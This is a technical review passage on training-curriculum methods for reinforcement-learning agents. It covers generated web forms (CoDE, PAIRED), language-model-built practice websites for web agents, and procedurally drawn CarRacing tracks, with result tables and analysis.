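| Primitives on the site | Returns of the two agents | PopRegret | Difficulty reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.8 and −0.8 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| 6 | −0.8 and −0.8 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| 6 | 1.9 and 1.9 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
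| 6 | 1.9 and −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.9 and −0.3 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.02 |

When every agent fails, the generator is penalized least for building small sites. Once one agent succeeds, the generator is rewarded for adding primitives, and its reward is slightly higher if the other agent still fails. Ignoring step penalties, returns range from −1 to 2, so two agents can produce a PopRegret of at most 1.5. At a weight of 0.2, regret contributes at most 0.3, while the difficulty reward contributes between −0.8 and 0.8. CoDE's generator therefore responds mostly to whether the best agent can finish the site, and regret has a smaller influence on which site of that size it builds.

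In practice, Gur and colleagues did not count primitives. They replaced N with

$$\hat{N} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_i = \text{SKIP} \mid a_{<i})$$

which gives more direct control over the generator's choices, and they multiplied the result by the best agent's return. For the penalty to remain a penalty, this multiplication must use the size of the return and ignore its sign. Under that reading, with both thresholds at zero, as in the main experiments, the difficulty reward is the 2021 budget again, apart from a constant factor and the sign.

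The budget gives a passive primitive, such as a footer, the same weight as an active one, such as a password box, although Gur and colleagues consider passive primitives easier for the learner. During training, the generator first shifted towards active primitives and later added more passive ones too. Gur and colleagues acknowledge that the number of primitives may not reflect difficulty in other kinds of task, and their preliminary tests suggested that the budget is unsuitable for tasks with no final state to reach.

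### Results on the test sites

Gur and colleagues built five kinds of test site by hand: login, address, payment, flight booking and shopping. The shopping site starts on a home page and continues with a login page and an address page. Each kind has four difficulty levels, with more primitives at higher levels. No learner trained on these sites. Training took about a week on a single CPU. Each learner's network had roughly 105,000 parameters, and the generator's had roughly 152,000. The results are averages over five runs.

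One baseline was PAIRED. Another rewarded the generator for learning progress, the absolute change in a single learner's return from one training step to the next, with no budget. A scheduled curriculum drew random primitives with a probability that rose to 1 over training, regardless of how the learner was doing. In the 2022 results, success rates were:

| Test site | Page elements | Instruction fields | Scheduled curriculum | Learning progress | PAIRED | CoDE |
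|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 35 | 5 | 3% | 23% | 20% | 92% |
| Address | 38 | 7 | 0% | 15% | 8% | 98% |
| Payment | 49 | 5 | 0% | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 60 | 7 | 0% | 2% | 20% | 95% |
| Shopping | 183 | 12 | 0% | 6% | 6% | 95% |

CoDE's success rate was at least four times that of the best alternative on every site. It also barely varied with the size of the site. The shopping site has five times as many elements as the login page, and CoDE's learner did slightly better on the shopping site.

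Gur and colleagues also tested domain randomization, which did poorly because the random sites were so complex that the agents never began to learn. But in mazes with 50 blocks, domain randomization had beaten PAIRED. The difference is probably because the random site generator chooses uniformly among the primitives and SKIP, so it hardly ever produces a short form, whereas a random maze often places the goal close to the learner. A random generator that first picked a size and then filled it would have been a fairer comparison, but Gur and colleagues do not report one.

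Uchendu and colleagues found random gMiniWoB sites just as hard to learn. They trained three standard methods, one of which imitated recorded attempts, on pools of one, five and ten sites from the easiest of the benchmark's three levels. Average returns over ten runs per setting were all negative, ranging from about −3 to −13, even when agents could practise repeatedly on a single site. The benchmark's difficulty measure ignores the length of a form, so even the easiest sites can be long.

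The second domain was the small grid world with keys, doors, balls and boxes. Rewards are sparser there than on the websites, because an agent earns one only by completing a subtask, which takes many steps. Often no agent earned anything, so regret was zero and training on regret alone stalled. CoDE completed the full sequence of subtasks 45% of the time, and PAIRED 16%.

### Which part did the work

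The 2021 experiments tested the two changes separately and together. PAIRED failed to learn on the websites, Flexible PAIRED did considerably better, and the budget improved both. Flexible b-PAIRED exceeded 80% success on the easiest level, and Jaques and Dennis give its overall rate as 75%, four times that of the best curriculum baseline. The scheduled curriculum was ahead of Flexible PAIRED early in training but fell back as its sites became too hard for the learner, which suggests that a beginner most needed small sites. Flexible b-PAIRED's generator also started with few elements on each page. Over time it built sites with fewer pages and more elements per page, and the share of active primitives rose from about 60%, the share random choice gives.

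In 2022, Gur and colleagues removed each part of CoDE in turn and found that both helped, but the difficulty reward mattered more. PopRegret alone learned much more slowly than the full method, though it still improved on tasks where PAIRED stalled, such as shopping and flight booking. The difficulty reward alone was enough for payment forms but fell short of the full method on more complicated sites.

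CoDE is sensitive to its settings. In the main experiments, both thresholds were 0 and each agent played each site twice (M = 2). Changing one setting at a time gave these success rates:

| Changed setting | Login, α = 0.8 | Flight, α = 0.8 | Login, α = 0.9 | Flight, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at −0.2 | 86% | 87% | 82% | 70% |
| Thresholds at 0.2 | 57% | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Four attempts per site | 66% | 49% | 84% | 85% |
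| Six attempts per site | 62% | 27% | 60% | 34% |

Gur and colleagues conclude that CoDE still outperforms the baselines across these settings, but on flight booking a threshold of 0.2 left it below PAIRED's 20%. They explain that a higher threshold makes the generator cautious, so it adds primitives only when the agents perform very strongly. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the stated rewards. Ignoring step penalties and discounting, a completed site earns 2 and a failed one at most 0, so raising the threshold from 0 to 0.2 should change how almost no attempts are classified. Perhaps the penalties were large enough to bring the rewards for many completed sites close to zero.

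Success may have fallen with more attempts because averaging over them removes luck, which accounts for much of the difference between two agents of about equal skill. If both agents succeed half the time, with rewards of +1 and −1, the expected PopRegret is 0.5 for one attempt each, 0.375 for two, 0.27 for four and 0.23 for six. A more accurate estimate of each agent's skill therefore gives the generator less to learn from. Gur and colleagues did not test this explanation, and more attempts per site may also have meant fewer different sites in training.

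Later work has found other ways around the missing signal. *Frontier Learning* (2026), by Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, trains language models on generated puzzles, where a level is a setting of the puzzle generator, such as the number of dice and their faces. Several such settings interact, so there is no simple count to use as a measure of difficulty. The model attempts each problem n times, and if s attempts succeed, the regret is

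$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[s \ge 1] - \frac{s}{n}$$

This is the best result minus the mean, both from the same model. Two successes in eight attempts give 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and no successes give zero, as in PAIRED. Faro and colleagues' method stores levels, replays those with high regret, makes small changes to them and occasionally draws a random level. It adds no reward for difficulty. On a task that asks for exact dice probabilities, it reached 71.8% accuracy after 500 training steps, compared with 33.3% for the best standard baseline. Accuracy was 33.5% without the small changes and 62.5% without the random draws. As with ACCEL in the mazes, most of the gain came from editing levels that the learner could already partly solve.

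Gur and colleagues did not compare CoDE with replay or editing. They also did not try their difficulty reward without a trained generator, for example by drawing primitives at random and making the site larger whenever the best agent succeeds. In mazes, random proposals with a good filter did at least as well as a trained generator. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that the best methods by then relied on curating and changing levels because PAIRED had so many practical problems. CoDE's results show that controlling the size of the sites made training work, but not whether the generator had to learn to do it.

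### New arrangements of familiar parts

Gur and colleagues built the five test sites from the same 40 primitives that the generator used in training. The arrangement of the login page was new to the learner, but the learner had practised many times with its username box, password box and buttons. CoDE's generator could even have produced a very similar page. Success rates above 90% therefore show that the learner can handle familiar elements in unfamiliar combinations, but not that it can handle boxes with different labels or underlying structures, as it would have to on a real website.

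Gur and colleagues ran a further experiment that bears on this. They extracted 3,500 primitives from 200 real websites for changing passwords, ordering food and shopping, and let CoDE's generator build with those. They put the number of possible sites at about 10³¹. (If the earlier figure of 10¹⁴ comes from nine choices among 40 primitives, nine choices among 3,500 give roughly this number.) They then tested the learner on held-out sites made from real web data:

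| Difficulty level | Login | Shopping | Address | Flight booking | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 62% | 44% | 36% | 29% | 23% |
| 2 | 63% | 36% | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 34% | 29% | 31% | 12% |
| 4 (hardest) | 44% | 31% | 38% | 23% | 9% |

Payment fell from 93% in the main experiment to between 9% and 23% here, and flight booking fell from 95% to 31% at best. Gur and colleagues attribute the drop to the mix of scraped primitives. Most were username, password and address fields, so the learner practised mainly on those. They cite flight booking, where performance dropped even though the test used the same primitives as before. Their explanation is plausible, because none of the 200 sites came from the travel domain.

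This explanation fits the login results better than the address results. Address fields were common in the scraped data, but the learner did worse on address forms than on shopping sites at the first three levels. Difficulty level doesn't explain much either, since success on address forms was about the same at level 4 as at level 1. If the skew is the main cause, the generator did not correct it. A generator that targets the learner's weaknesses should build more payment forms when the learner cannot fill them in. But when card fields are rare among 3,500 choices, an untrained generator seldom places one, so it seldom learns whether doing so increases its reward.

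Last, Gur and colleagues tested the learner trained on scraped primitives on the hand-made test sites. Success ranged from 90% on address forms to 0% on enter-text, a MiniWoB task with six elements on the page and one field to fill in. The learner trained on hand-made primitives solved that task every time. A page with 38 elements was easier than a page with six, presumably because the learner had seen more boxes like those on the larger page. The learner also did much better on hand-made address forms than on real ones, which suggests that the hand-made primitives are simpler or more uniform.

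Gur and colleagues do not report the opposite test, from hand-made primitives to real websites, which would be closer to how people would want to use such an agent. They also give no results for PAIRED or domain randomization on the scraped primitives, so it is unclear whether the difficulty reward still helps when the generator has 3,500 primitives to choose from.

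## Websites generated for language-model agents

The agents Gur and colleagues trained on gMiniWoB started with no knowledge of forms. Web agents are now usually language models, or vision-language models that also take in images, and have already been trained on many forms as part of their general training. In *WEBLICA*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. It completed 28.6% of the tasks before they trained it further.

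A language-model agent has little use for a curriculum that begins with a single text box, but it still needs somewhere to practise. Live sites block automated visitors, time out and change without notice, and a mistake there can affect other people. Researchers can host their own sites, but WebArena, a widely used set, has only five because people had to build them by hand. There are few working sites that return to their starting state on request and let a program judge whether the agent has finished. In 2026, four teams published systems in which a language model writes the code for such sites from a short brief, whereas earlier generators picked from a list of primitives.

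### How Weblica turns a brief into a site

Weblica, which Kar and colleagues built at Apple, produces its synthetic sites as follows.

1. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the learner's family, attempts the tasks in Online-Mind2Web.
2. GPT-5.2 examines screenshots from the successful and failed attempts and lists the skills they involve, such as opening a dropdown menu. This gives 19,721 skills, which the pipeline sorts into 144 groups.
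3. Each new site gets a target skill or group, a category drawn at random from 1,160 (banking or yoga studio, for example) and a visual style drawn from 961.
4. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes the site in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and an image model supplies the pictures. Each site comes with at least ten tasks.
5. Claude Code opens the site in an automated browser, takes screenshots and revises the code until the site and its tasks appear to work.

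The training set has 2,560 sites and 44,227 tasks, about 17 per site. Another 250 sites are used for validation. The sites have no backend server and keep information such as the contents of a shopping cart in the browser's storage. Resetting a site takes at most about 0.15 seconds.

The 144 groups, 1,160 categories and 961 styles allow about 160 million briefs, far fewer than the 10¹⁴ tasks that Gur and colleagues estimated for their 40 primitives. But a brief leaves most of the site unspecified, so the coding model's tendencies now determine much of what the learner encounters. When Kar and colleagues left out the category and style, the sites converged on a narrow range of designs and content.

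Weblica's checker is also a language model, GPT-4o. It receives the task, a list of criteria, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and labels each attempt "correct", "incorrect" or "website failure". Training discards attempts labeled "website failure", so a broken page doesn't count against the agent. The checker agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time.

Kar and colleagues also recorded real websites and replayed them offline, which gave 15,600 more environments. A page's requests contain timestamps and session codes that differ on every visit, so the recording has no response that matches the new request. The pipeline finds these values by comparing a recording with a replay, and writes rules to ignore them. It keeps a recording only if an agent can complete the task with the network cut off.

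### Finding and repairing hidden faults

Claude Code checks Weblica's sites largely by looking at them, but a site that looks right can still have defects. To measure these, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 sites with 6,842 tasks in six domains, including shopping, banking and healthcare. Before repair, the sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed at all.

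One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. Each page was plausible on its own, but the product list gave the price as $24.99 and the product page gave it as $34.99. No learner could have completed the task, because "Add to cart" changed the page but not the stored cart, the cart page was missing, and no button could mark the order as placed.

To make such faults detectable, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues store each site as a scaffold, a structured description of its pages, links, database and tasks, with markers on the buttons that change the database. Each task includes a condition on the stored data that is true when the task is complete.

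1. Ordinary code looks for unreachable pages, dead links, invalid data and page elements tied to database fields that do not exist.
2. Four verifiers, each a copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions, look for faults in structure, content, consistency between pages and feasibility. A fault that one verifier finds triggers a new check by the verifiers whose area it could affect.
3. The pipeline ranks the faults by severity, by how many other faults depend on them and by how many pages and tasks they touch, less the cost of repair. It repairs them in that order and rechecks only the affected parts.
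4. It repeats this until no critical fault remains and a search finds, for each task, a sequence of actions that completes it.

In gMiniWoB, the Petri net guaranteed that every site was solvable. This pipeline has to establish feasibility task by task, and repair raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%. Because the same kind of search guides the repairs and measures the result, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also replayed a sample of 240 tasks by hand and found 91.7% of them executable. Repair took 18 minutes per site.

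During training, ordinary actions such as scrolling follow fixed rules. When the learner presses a marked button, a language model proposes a change to the database, and the simulator accepts it only if it touches permitted fields and keeps the data valid. The reward at each step is

$$r_k = \mathbb{1}[\text{task complete}] + \alpha\left(\Psi(s_{k+1}) - \Psi(s_k)\right) - \gamma\,\epsilon_k - \eta$$

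Here Ψ is the share of intermediate conditions that the stored data satisfy, ε is 1 if the simulator rejected a change and 0 otherwise, and η is a penalty per step. The middle term works like the potential in the 2018 flight-booking task. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues set α = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and η = 0.01. The mouse task has five conditions: the right product page, a suitable price, the item in the cart, a valid checkout form and a placed order. If these count equally, a learner that completes the purchase in ten steps receives 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. One that puts the mouse in the cart but makes no further progress before the 40-step limit receives 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

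### Sites built from tasks, and copies of real sites

*INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by writing the tasks before the website. The system takes a page from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and derives a one-line description and a visual design from it. A language model writes tasks that suit the description, then the data and functions those tasks require, and finally the pages, which all share the same functions. The system runs tests derived from the tasks, and the model corrects the code for up to eight rounds. After that, 1.5% of sites still failed a test. The system tests only what the tasks need, because errors elsewhere on the site rarely affect the learner. For each task, it also writes a checker that gives partial credit. The checker for a newsletter task awards 0.35 for submitting a valid request, 0.30 for a matching stored record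 and 0.35 for the confirmation. Each site costs about $1.93 and takes about 20 minutes to generate.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, a system that copies existing websites. A coding agent receives screenshots of the original and writes the pages, the server, a database and functions for querying it. The agent then uses the site through an automated browser and fixes the bugs it finds. A language model writes each task together with a short program that finds the answer in the database. For "sort the apartments in Columbus by price and name the first", the program runs the same query. The program's output becomes the answer that the checker expects, and the task is invalid if the program fails. Building a site and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The agent failed to produce a usable copy for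 39 of 136 websites, often because the script to start the server was missing.

### Impossible tasks and wrong checkers

Gur and colleagues used primitives to avoid incoherent forms, such as one with a "First Name" label above a username box. That problem has mostly gone, because current models write coherent forms, and human raters gave VeriEnv's copies 4.7 out of 5 for appearance. Content faults still occur, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that they were the most common type in their unrepaired sites. But when they put single faults back into repaired sites, content faults harmed learning modestly, while missing buttons and impossible goals harmed it most.

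Generated tasks can be impossible even when the website works. *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks for WebArena's existing sites by having GPT-4.1 try out different parts of each page and propose goals. Some of these goals refer to options or accounts that don't exist. SynthAgent therefore rewrites a task during the attempt if the task mentions something missing or lacks a detail such as a username, or if the agent has stalled. Afterwards, it removes wasted steps from the recording. With both corrections, 96.5% of recordings showed a completed task, compared with 47.4% without the rewriting. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate the recordings raised its score on WebArena from 8.8% to 20.8%, compared with 15.9% without the rewriting. The models were trained and tested on the same sites, though with different tasks, so the result measures adaptation to a known site.

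A wrong checker is harder to notice, since the site and the task may both be fine. Human reviewers judged 100 InfiniteWeb tasks along with their checkers and accepted 95. In a sample of about 30 from VeriEnv, reviewers found 90% of tasks executable but only 76% of checkers correct. These checker errors usually arose because resetting the database filled it with different random data, which made the stored answer out of date. Rerunning the query easily fixes this.

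### Gains on outside benchmarks

The table gives success rates in per cent. Online-Mind2Web appears three times, but the teams used different learners and scoring set-ups, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| System | Learner | Benchmark | Comparison | Trained on the system's sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weblica | Qwen3-VL-8B | Online-Mind2Web | 28.6 | 39.2 |
| Weblica | Qwen3-VL-8B | DeepShop (shopping) | 24.1 | 34.2 |
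| Weblica | Qwen3-VL-8B | WebTailBench (less common tasks) | 21.8 | 33.5 |
| InfiniteWeb | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Online-Mind2Web | 23.0 | 28.7 |
| InfiniteWeb | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld (desktop programs) | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web | 13.2 | 20.5 |
| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9 | 13.9 |
| Verified scaffolds | Small network | WebArena (180 tasks) | 12.4 | 18.6 |
| Verified scaffolds | Small network | WebShop | 29.6 | 43.8 |
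| Verified scaffolds | Small network | MiniWoB++ | 38.9 | 55.4 |

The baseline is the same model before training in the first seven rows and the same network trained on unrepaired sites in the last three.

Part of Weblica's gain came from imitating 51,700 successful recordings by the larger model before reinforcement learning, though Kar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning added more. Synthetic sites alone gave 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web and recorded sites alone gave 35.3%, while mixing the two did not help further. The synthetic sites may favour Online-Mind2Web because the list of skills came from attempts at that benchmark. However, the gains on the other two benchmarks were about as large, so this bias cannot explain much of the improvement.

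InfiniteWeb has the most informative comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained UI-TARS on 600 tasks from sites that Claude Code had built with the same underlying model but without their pipeline. The resulting agent reached 23.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 25.2% on OSWorld, hardly better than with no training. Generating many websites is therefore not enough to make them useful for training. The Claude Code sites averaged 4.9 pages, compared with 12.6 for the pipeline's sites, and their pages were less consistent with one another.

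The verified scaffolds were used with a very different learner, a network much like gMiniWoB's that has fewer than 10 million parameters, reads the DOM and learns without a language model. Repair accounted for over half of the network's gain on WebShop and MiniWoB++, and partial rewards accounted for the rest. On WebArena, repair alone raised success from 12.4% to 14.7%, an increase within the margin of error.

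### Who chooses the next site

None of the four generators estimates regret, and none changes which sites it builds as the learner improves. InfiniteWeb samples pages from Common Crawl. VeriEnv takes its websites from a benchmark's list, excluding those in the test set. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues spread their sites over six domains.

Weblica extracts skills from an agent's successful and failed attempts alike and ranks them by how often they occur. A common skill that the agent has already mastered therefore gets a site before a rare one that it always fails. The attempts also come from the 32-billion-parameter model, not from the learner. The ranking is useful for showing what the benchmark requires, but it does not show where the learner is weak.

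The learner's current success does enter at a later stage, through the training method. Weblica, InfiniteWeb and several other systems use variants of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The learner attempts each task n times, and the method reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all n attempts fail or all succeed, there is nothing to reinforce. For a learner with success rate p, the chance of a mixed group is

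$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For n = 2, the probability of a mixed group (one with both successes and failures) is 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability. With n = 4, a task that the learner completes half the time gives a mixed group 88% of the time, while a task it completes once in fifty attempts does so only 8% of the time. Weblica runs extra attempts and keeps the mixed groups. This is effectively curation by learnability, but it happens after the attempts have been run and doesn't influence what the generator makes next.

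Many generated tasks can be wasted in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran UI-TARS four times on each of 4,000 generated tasks, and under a pass-or-fail reward the four scores differed on only 174 of them. Partial credit raised the number to 767, but about four-fifths of the tasks still gave the agent no difference in scores to learn from.

Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MintAct*, filter some practice tasks by difficulty in advance. They train one model to use phones, desktops, websites and software tools, partly in synthetic environments that imitate phone and desktop systems. For phone and desktop tasks, they run the model eight times on each candidate and prefer tasks with a success rate near 50%. They apply a similar rule to tool use, but describe no such filter for their 10,000 web tasks, which come from Weblica's synthetic sites. Because the selection takes place before reinforcement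 learning begins, tasks near 50% at the start will become easy as the model improves.

*DeliveryGym* (2026), which trains agents to plan delivery rounds, offers some evidence that it helps to measure an agent's weaknesses again during training. After 100 updates, agents whose curriculum followed their weaknesses throughout training earned 10% more from deliveries than agents whose curriculum was fixed to their weaknesses at the start, and 18% more than agents trained with uniform sampling.

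Other systems let success steer the generator itself, though not specifically for websites. *AutoGym* (2026) describes a generator of checkable practice environments that groups a model's results by skill. It makes skills with less than 30% success easier in the next round and those above 80% harder. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for design tasks:

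$$d_{t+1} = \text{clip}\left(d_t + \beta(\text{acc}_t - \tau),\ 0,\ D\right)$$

The difficulty d, which stays between 0 and D, rises when the success rate acc exceeds the target τ and falls when it is below. The target is about 0.5 because a group of attempts is then most likely to include both successes and failures. With β = 2, six successes in eight attempts raise d by 0.5, and one success in eight lowers it by 0.75. This rule is similar to CoDE's difficulty reward but doesn't need a trained generator.

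For web agents, the nearest equivalent is WebRL, an earlier system that, as Chae and colleagues describe it, adapts the training tasks to the agent's weaknesses over time. It changes only the tasks, using WebArena's existing websites. Generation time is one likely reason why nobody has applied the full 2021 method here. A gMiniWoB site took a handful of choices, whereas the sites generated for language-model agents take 20 to 80 minutes each, and a generator that learns by trial and error would need a great many. Replay would be much faster, because it could rescore Weblica's 44,227 stored tasks. Kar and colleagues expect better curricula to bring further gains but have not tried one of this kind.

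Any such signal depends on the checker. If the checker wrongly passes a random 12% of attempts at an impossible task, a group of four attempts will contain both passes and failures 40% of the time. A filter that selects mixed groups would keep many of these, and the learner would train on the checker's mistakes. VeriEnv's out-of-date answers would do less damage, because they fail every attempt and the filter drops the group. The design-task system guards against wrongly passed attempts by setting an environment aside for human review if the learned judge's scores keep rising while those of an expert or a separate judge stay flat.

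## Race tracks drawn as curves

Training on a race track needs no separate checker, because the simulator counts how much of the track the car has covered. Jiang and colleagues used this count in the paper that introduced robust replay, where they ran their methods on mazes and on CarRacing, a driving game from OpenAI's Gym collection of reinforcement-learning tasks. They changed how the game represents a track so that a generator can specify one by choosing 12 points.

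### The driving task

Before each action, the learner receives a color image of 96 by 96 pixels. Most of it shows the car and the nearby road from above, and a strip along the bottom shows the latest action and the score so far. The learner picks three numbers, for steering, gas and brake, and the simulator applies them for eight simulation steps.

The track is a closed loop of L tiles. The learner earns 1000/L points the first time it drives over each tile and loses 0.1 points at every step, so the tiles in a full lap are worth 1,000 points on a track of any length. On a track of 250 tiles, each tile is worth 4 points. A learner that covers 100 of them in the 1,000 steps allowed earns 400 − 100 = 300, and one that finishes the lap in 600 steps earns 1000 − 60 = 940.

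Even a beginner that drives over ten tiles before sliding onto the grass gets a reward for each one, whereas in the mazes the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal. Rewards this frequent are called dense.

### How twelve points become a loop

A Bézier curve is a smooth curve that a formula computes from a few control points. For four points, P₀ to P₃, the formula is

$$B(t) = (1-t)^3P_0 + 3(1-t)^2t\,P_1 + 3(1-t)t^2P_2 + t^3P_3$$

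As t goes from 0 to 1, B(t) moves from P₀ to P₃. It leaves P₀ heading towards P₁ and reaches P₃ from the direction of P₂. The curve bends towards P₁ and P₂ but usually doesn't pass through them. With points at (0, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 0), it forms a hairpin bend that starts straight up, reaches (1.5, 2.25) at t = 0.5 and arrives at (3, 0) heading straight down. A closed loop consists of several such pieces, each starting where the previous one ended and in the same direction, with the last ending where the first began.

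In the modified version of CarRacing, every track is a closed Bézier curve with up to 12 control points. A trained generator places the points one at a time on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step, its network receives a grid marking the points placed so far, the step number and 16 random numbers, then chooses an unused cell for the next point. After the last choice, the program scales the grid up to the size of the playing field and draws the road. Domain randomization draws the same kind of curve from randomly chosen points.

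Any choice of cells produces a loop that a car can drive around. The curve always closes, fixed limits on curvature keep the bends from getting too tight, the grid spacing keeps the road from overlapping itself too much, and the simulator starts the car on the road. In Dennis and colleagues' tile-by-tile mazes, by contrast, the generator can wall off the goal and make a level impossible. The design space is also fairly small. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose 12 cells out of 100, which is close to the estimate for gMiniWoB's websites and far below the number of possible mazes.

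Jiang and colleagues also tried a finer parameterization, in which the generator chose exact coordinates for each point instead of a grid cell. These generators learned more slowly and tended to stay close to random choices or drift back to them. The coarse grid excluded some possible tracks but made the generator easier to train.

### Twenty Formula 1 tracks

For the test, Jiang and colleagues copied 20 real Formula 1 circuits, including Monaco, Monza and Silverstone. They left out Suzuka and Montreal because parts of each track overlap. None of the 20 can be drawn with 12 control points, so no generator in these experiments could have produced them. The circuits also take longer to drive, and the step limit rises from 1,000 in training to between 1,500 and 2,500.

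A circuit as a whole is new to the learner, but some of its parts may be familiar, because the learner steers by the stretch of road around the car, and random curves sometimes contain hairpins or two stretches of road running side by side. The test therefore resembles the one for the gMiniWoB agents, which met familiar text boxes in new arrangements.

Under the reward formula, a car on a circuit with a limit of 2,000 steps scores −200 if it covers no tiles and uses all its time, and 800 if it finishes the lap at the last moment. The limits average 1,950 steps, so an average score of R means the car covered, on average, at most (R + 195)/1000 of the track.

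### Random tracks, PAIRED and replay

Each method trained its learners for 5 million steps, in ten separate runs. These are the average returns on three of the circuits and on all 20:

| Training method | Italy | Monaco | USA | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 461 | 268 | 263 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 132 | −28 | −119 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 371 | 256 | 120 | 293 |
| Original replay | 588 | 360 | 243 | 408 |
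| Robust replay | 625 | 486 | 381 | 534 |
| AttentionAgent (one run) | 798 | 835 | −192 | 477 |

Learners trained on random tracks, a form of domain randomization, covered up to about half of the average circuit, while PAIRED's learners covered a fifth at most. Domain randomization had failed outright in the hardest mazes of 2020. Jiang and colleagues attribute its better result on the tracks to the dense rewards and to the hairpins that random curves occasionally contain.

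Robust replay had the highest average score, and on every circuit it either came first among the five curriculum methods or was within a standard error of the best. Its worst attempts were also better than the other methods' on many circuits, which is consistent with it being designed to reduce the largest regret. As in the mazes, it made half as many policy updates as the original replay.

AttentionAgent is an earlier driving agent whose network uses self-attention, a way of weighting the parts of an image by their relevance. Its creators trained it for 8.2 billion steps, and Jiang and colleagues report using less than 0.25% as many. AttentionAgent beat robust replay on ten of the 20 circuits, but its scores ranged from 835 in Monaco to −192 in the USA. Only one trained copy was available, so its average is less certain than the others.

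REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED) combines the two methods. It keeps PAIRED's generator, protagonist and antagonist, and gives each of the two learners its own store of tracks. Before each episode, the algorithm randomly chooses one of two procedures:

- The generator draws a new track, and both learners drive it without training on it. The difference between their returns trains the generator. The algorithm also scores the track separately for each learner and may add it to that learner's store.
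- Each learner drives a track from its own store and trains on it.

The generator and the two stores are all designed to produce high regret. Jiang and colleagues proved that, as a result, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as low as possible if training reaches an equilibrium. The guarantee for the original replay method has an extra term that this one does not.

REPAIRED scored far above PAIRED but slightly below domain randomization. The 48-point gap is less than two standard errors, so REPAIRED may not be worse than domain randomization, but there is no sign that the trained generator helped. The stores probably limited the harm the generator did, because they keep tracks available after it stops proposing similar ones.

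### How PAIRED collapsed

PAIRED's generator cannot draw an impossible track, so impossible levels were not what went wrong. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues followed the returns of both learners and the complexity of the tracks throughout training. The collapse went as follows:

1. Early in training, the generator finds tracks on which the antagonist earns more than the protagonist. Its reward is the size of that gap, so it proposes more of them.
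2. The protagonist's return on the training tracks levels off, while the antagonist continues to do well.
3. After about 2 million steps, the tracks become much simpler. The antagonist collects most of the points on a simple track and the protagonist still does badly, so the gap stays open.
4. The protagonist practises on almost nothing but simple tracks and doesn't master them. At 5 million steps it still cannot drive a plain round track that the antagonist finds easy.

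To illustrate the third step, suppose the protagonist earns about 50 points on any track. If the antagonist earns 400 on a track with many bends, the generator's reward is about 350. If it earns 850 on a plain ring, the reward is about 800. Adding bends would lower the antagonist's return and therefore the generator's reward.

Regret is supposed to favor the easiest track on which the learner falls short, and the ring is that track. But the generator moves on to harder tracks only after the learner masters the easy ones, and here the learner fails to improve. Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED's protagonists eventually could not even drive the tracks of the original CarRacing game, which are simpler than the Bézier curves.

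PAIRED stalled in web navigation because its generator received almost no reward. On the race tracks, the generator receives a high reward throughout training, but that reward no longer leads to useful practice.

Both learners train with the same algorithm on the same tracks, so their differences must come from their random starting weights and early experience. Mediratta and colleagues treat the protagonist's problem as one of exploration, in which it settles on a poor way of driving and stops trying the actions that would lead to a better one.

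### Entropy, imitation and an evolutionary generator

The researchers tried three repairs. The first adds an entropy bonus to the training of the generator and both learners. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

The generator's entropy ranges from 0, when it always chooses the same cell, to ln 100 ≈ 4.6, when it gives each of the 100 grid cells the same probability. In the 2021 experiments, PAIRED's generator received no entropy bonus. In mazes its entropy fell sharply during training, and it often produced nearly empty mazes. The repaired version for tracks adds 0.1 times the generator's entropy to its reward, and 0.05 times the learners' entropy to theirs.

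The second repair is behavior cloning, in which one learner imitates another. The antagonist can already drive the tracks, so the protagonist can use it as a teacher. Its training objective gains a term that penalizes differences between the two policies:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi^P) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\pi^P) + c\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^A \,\|\, \pi^P)$$

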